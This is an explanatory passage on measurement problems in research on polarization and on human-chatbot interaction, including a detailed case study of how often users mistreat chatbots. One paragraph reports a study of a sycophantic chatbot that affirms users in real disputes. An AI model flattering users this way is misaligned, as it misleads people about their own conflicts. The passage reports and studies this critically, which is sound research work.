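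Results from feeling thermometers depend on whom people rate. Piccardi and colleagues asked about people in the other party rather than its politicians. Many studies report the gap between ratings of the two parties, which can shrink even if no one feels warmer toward the other party. If someone's rating of their own party falls from 70 to 68 and their rating of the other stays at 20, the gap shrinks from 50 to 48, which counts as a two-point drop in affective polarization.

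People's opinions of a chatbot are a poor guide to how it affects them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers recruited 2,800 people to discuss a real dispute with a sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. One group saw no label. The others saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it might be sycophantic, or that warning with a description of the possible harms. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot, but not how strongly they felt they were in the right or how much they intended to repair the relationship. If researchers had measured only people's opinions of the chatbot, the warnings would have looked successful.

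Intentions are closer to what matters in a quarrel, but people don't always act on them. The chatbots that drew promises from some Reddit users did not measurably reduce toxic comments. For Joel, a better measure would be whether, a month later, he had called Marta or repaid any of the $600, preferably based on both their accounts.

Behavioural measures still need interpretation. If people write fewer toxic replies when toxic posts are hidden from them, they may have become more civil or may just have fewer insults to answer. To find out which, researchers would have to show the same provocative post to them and to people who still see toxic posts, then compare the replies.

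### A full case: hostility toward chatbots

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, had to deal with many of these problems in one dataset. To find out how often users mistreat chatbots, they studied 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023. Most of the conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test and compare models. The models are old and the site's visitors were often trying to provoke them, so the mistreatment rates don't describe ordinary use today.

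The researchers used two detectors. One was a list of word patterns for insults, threats, swearing and several kinds of pressure on the chatbot. The other was the harassment and hate categories of OpenAI's moderation classifier. The two barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier flagged only about a tenth of the messages that matched the word list.

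Much of the disagreement arises because the detectors measure different things. The classifier detects toxic text regardless of its target, so it can flag a user who asks for a racist joke, even though the joke isn't aimed at the chatbot. The word list is meant to detect hostility toward the chatbot, but it often flags swearing in stories or pasted text.

Together, the detectors flagged 3.0% of users' messages. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked samples of the flagged messages to estimate how many were genuine mistreatment of the chatbot. Multiplying each group's size by its share of genuine cases gives the corrected rate.

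| Flagged by | Share of all messages | Genuine | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 1.90% | 39.5% | 0.75% |
| Both | 0.22% | 35.0% | 0.08% |
| Classifier only | 0.88% | 8.1% | 0.07% |
| Total | 3.00% | | 0.90% |

False alarms made up more than two-thirds of the raw rate. One of the researchers relabelled 107 of the sampled items without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels matched on 83% to 100% of them, depending on the task. About half of the genuine cases found with the word list were pressure or unwanted requests, so the rate of insults and threats alone would be even lower.

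This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add missed cases. When the same researcher read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, four contained mistreatment, though none of the four was an insult or a threat. If those 29 were typical, about 13% of all messages would contain mistreatment that both detectors had missed, and the corrected rate of 0.90% would be far too low. They probably weren't typical, because they all came from a small part of the dataset, so the amount of mistreatment the detectors missed is still largely unknown.

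In conversations with at least twelve user messages, flags for insults, threats, swearing and hateful terms also rose, from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. The same conversations are counted throughout, so the rise can't come from calmer users leaving early. But most of the flags were for swearing, and only 11.5% of those were genuine. Weighting each category by its frequency suggests that about one in seven of these flags overall was genuine. The trend may still be real, but Zeng and colleagues don't report whether false alarms were equally common early and late in a conversation.

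Models differed widely in how much hostility they received. The share of conversations that the classifier flagged for harassment ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. To test whether the second model provoked its users, the researchers separated selection, meaning differences in who uses a model and what they bring to it, from elicitation, meaning hostility that follows the model's replies. A user's first message comes before any reply, so the model can't have provoked it during that conversation.

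Flag rates across models ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% for first messages, but only from 0.34% to 2.26% for later ones. Removing repeated opening messages narrowed the first range, but it was still wider than the second. Most of the difference between models therefore seems to come from their users.

The split is rough because someone who arrives angry may not swear until the third message, so selection also affects the later messages. The dataset also doesn't show which users had chosen a particular model and which were comparing two anonymous ones. The classifier mostly flags toxic text that isn't aimed at the chatbot. According to the table, only about 13% of its flags marked genuine mistreatment, so the result may mainly reflect which models attracted people who wanted toxic text.

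Users were also more likely to be hostile after the chatbot apologized. The word list flagged 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of the others. When the researchers adjusted for factors such as refusals and the length of the previous reply, the odds of a hostile message were 56% higher after an apology. Adjusting for whether the user's previous message was hostile reduced the increase to 25%. In comparisons between models, however, those that apologized more received less hostility after their replies.

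Zeng and colleagues make no causal claim about apologies. Chatbots tend to apologize when they have made a mistake or the user has complained, and either could also explain why the next message is hostile. The analysis doesn't adjust for the quality of the answer, and more than half of the genuine apologies came without a useful one, so users may have been reacting to that instead. The data also contain no user identifiers, so the researchers couldn't compare the same person's reactions across conversations. An experiment could test whether apologies cause hostility by randomly adding an apology to some replies, leaving the rest of the text the same, and comparing what users write next.
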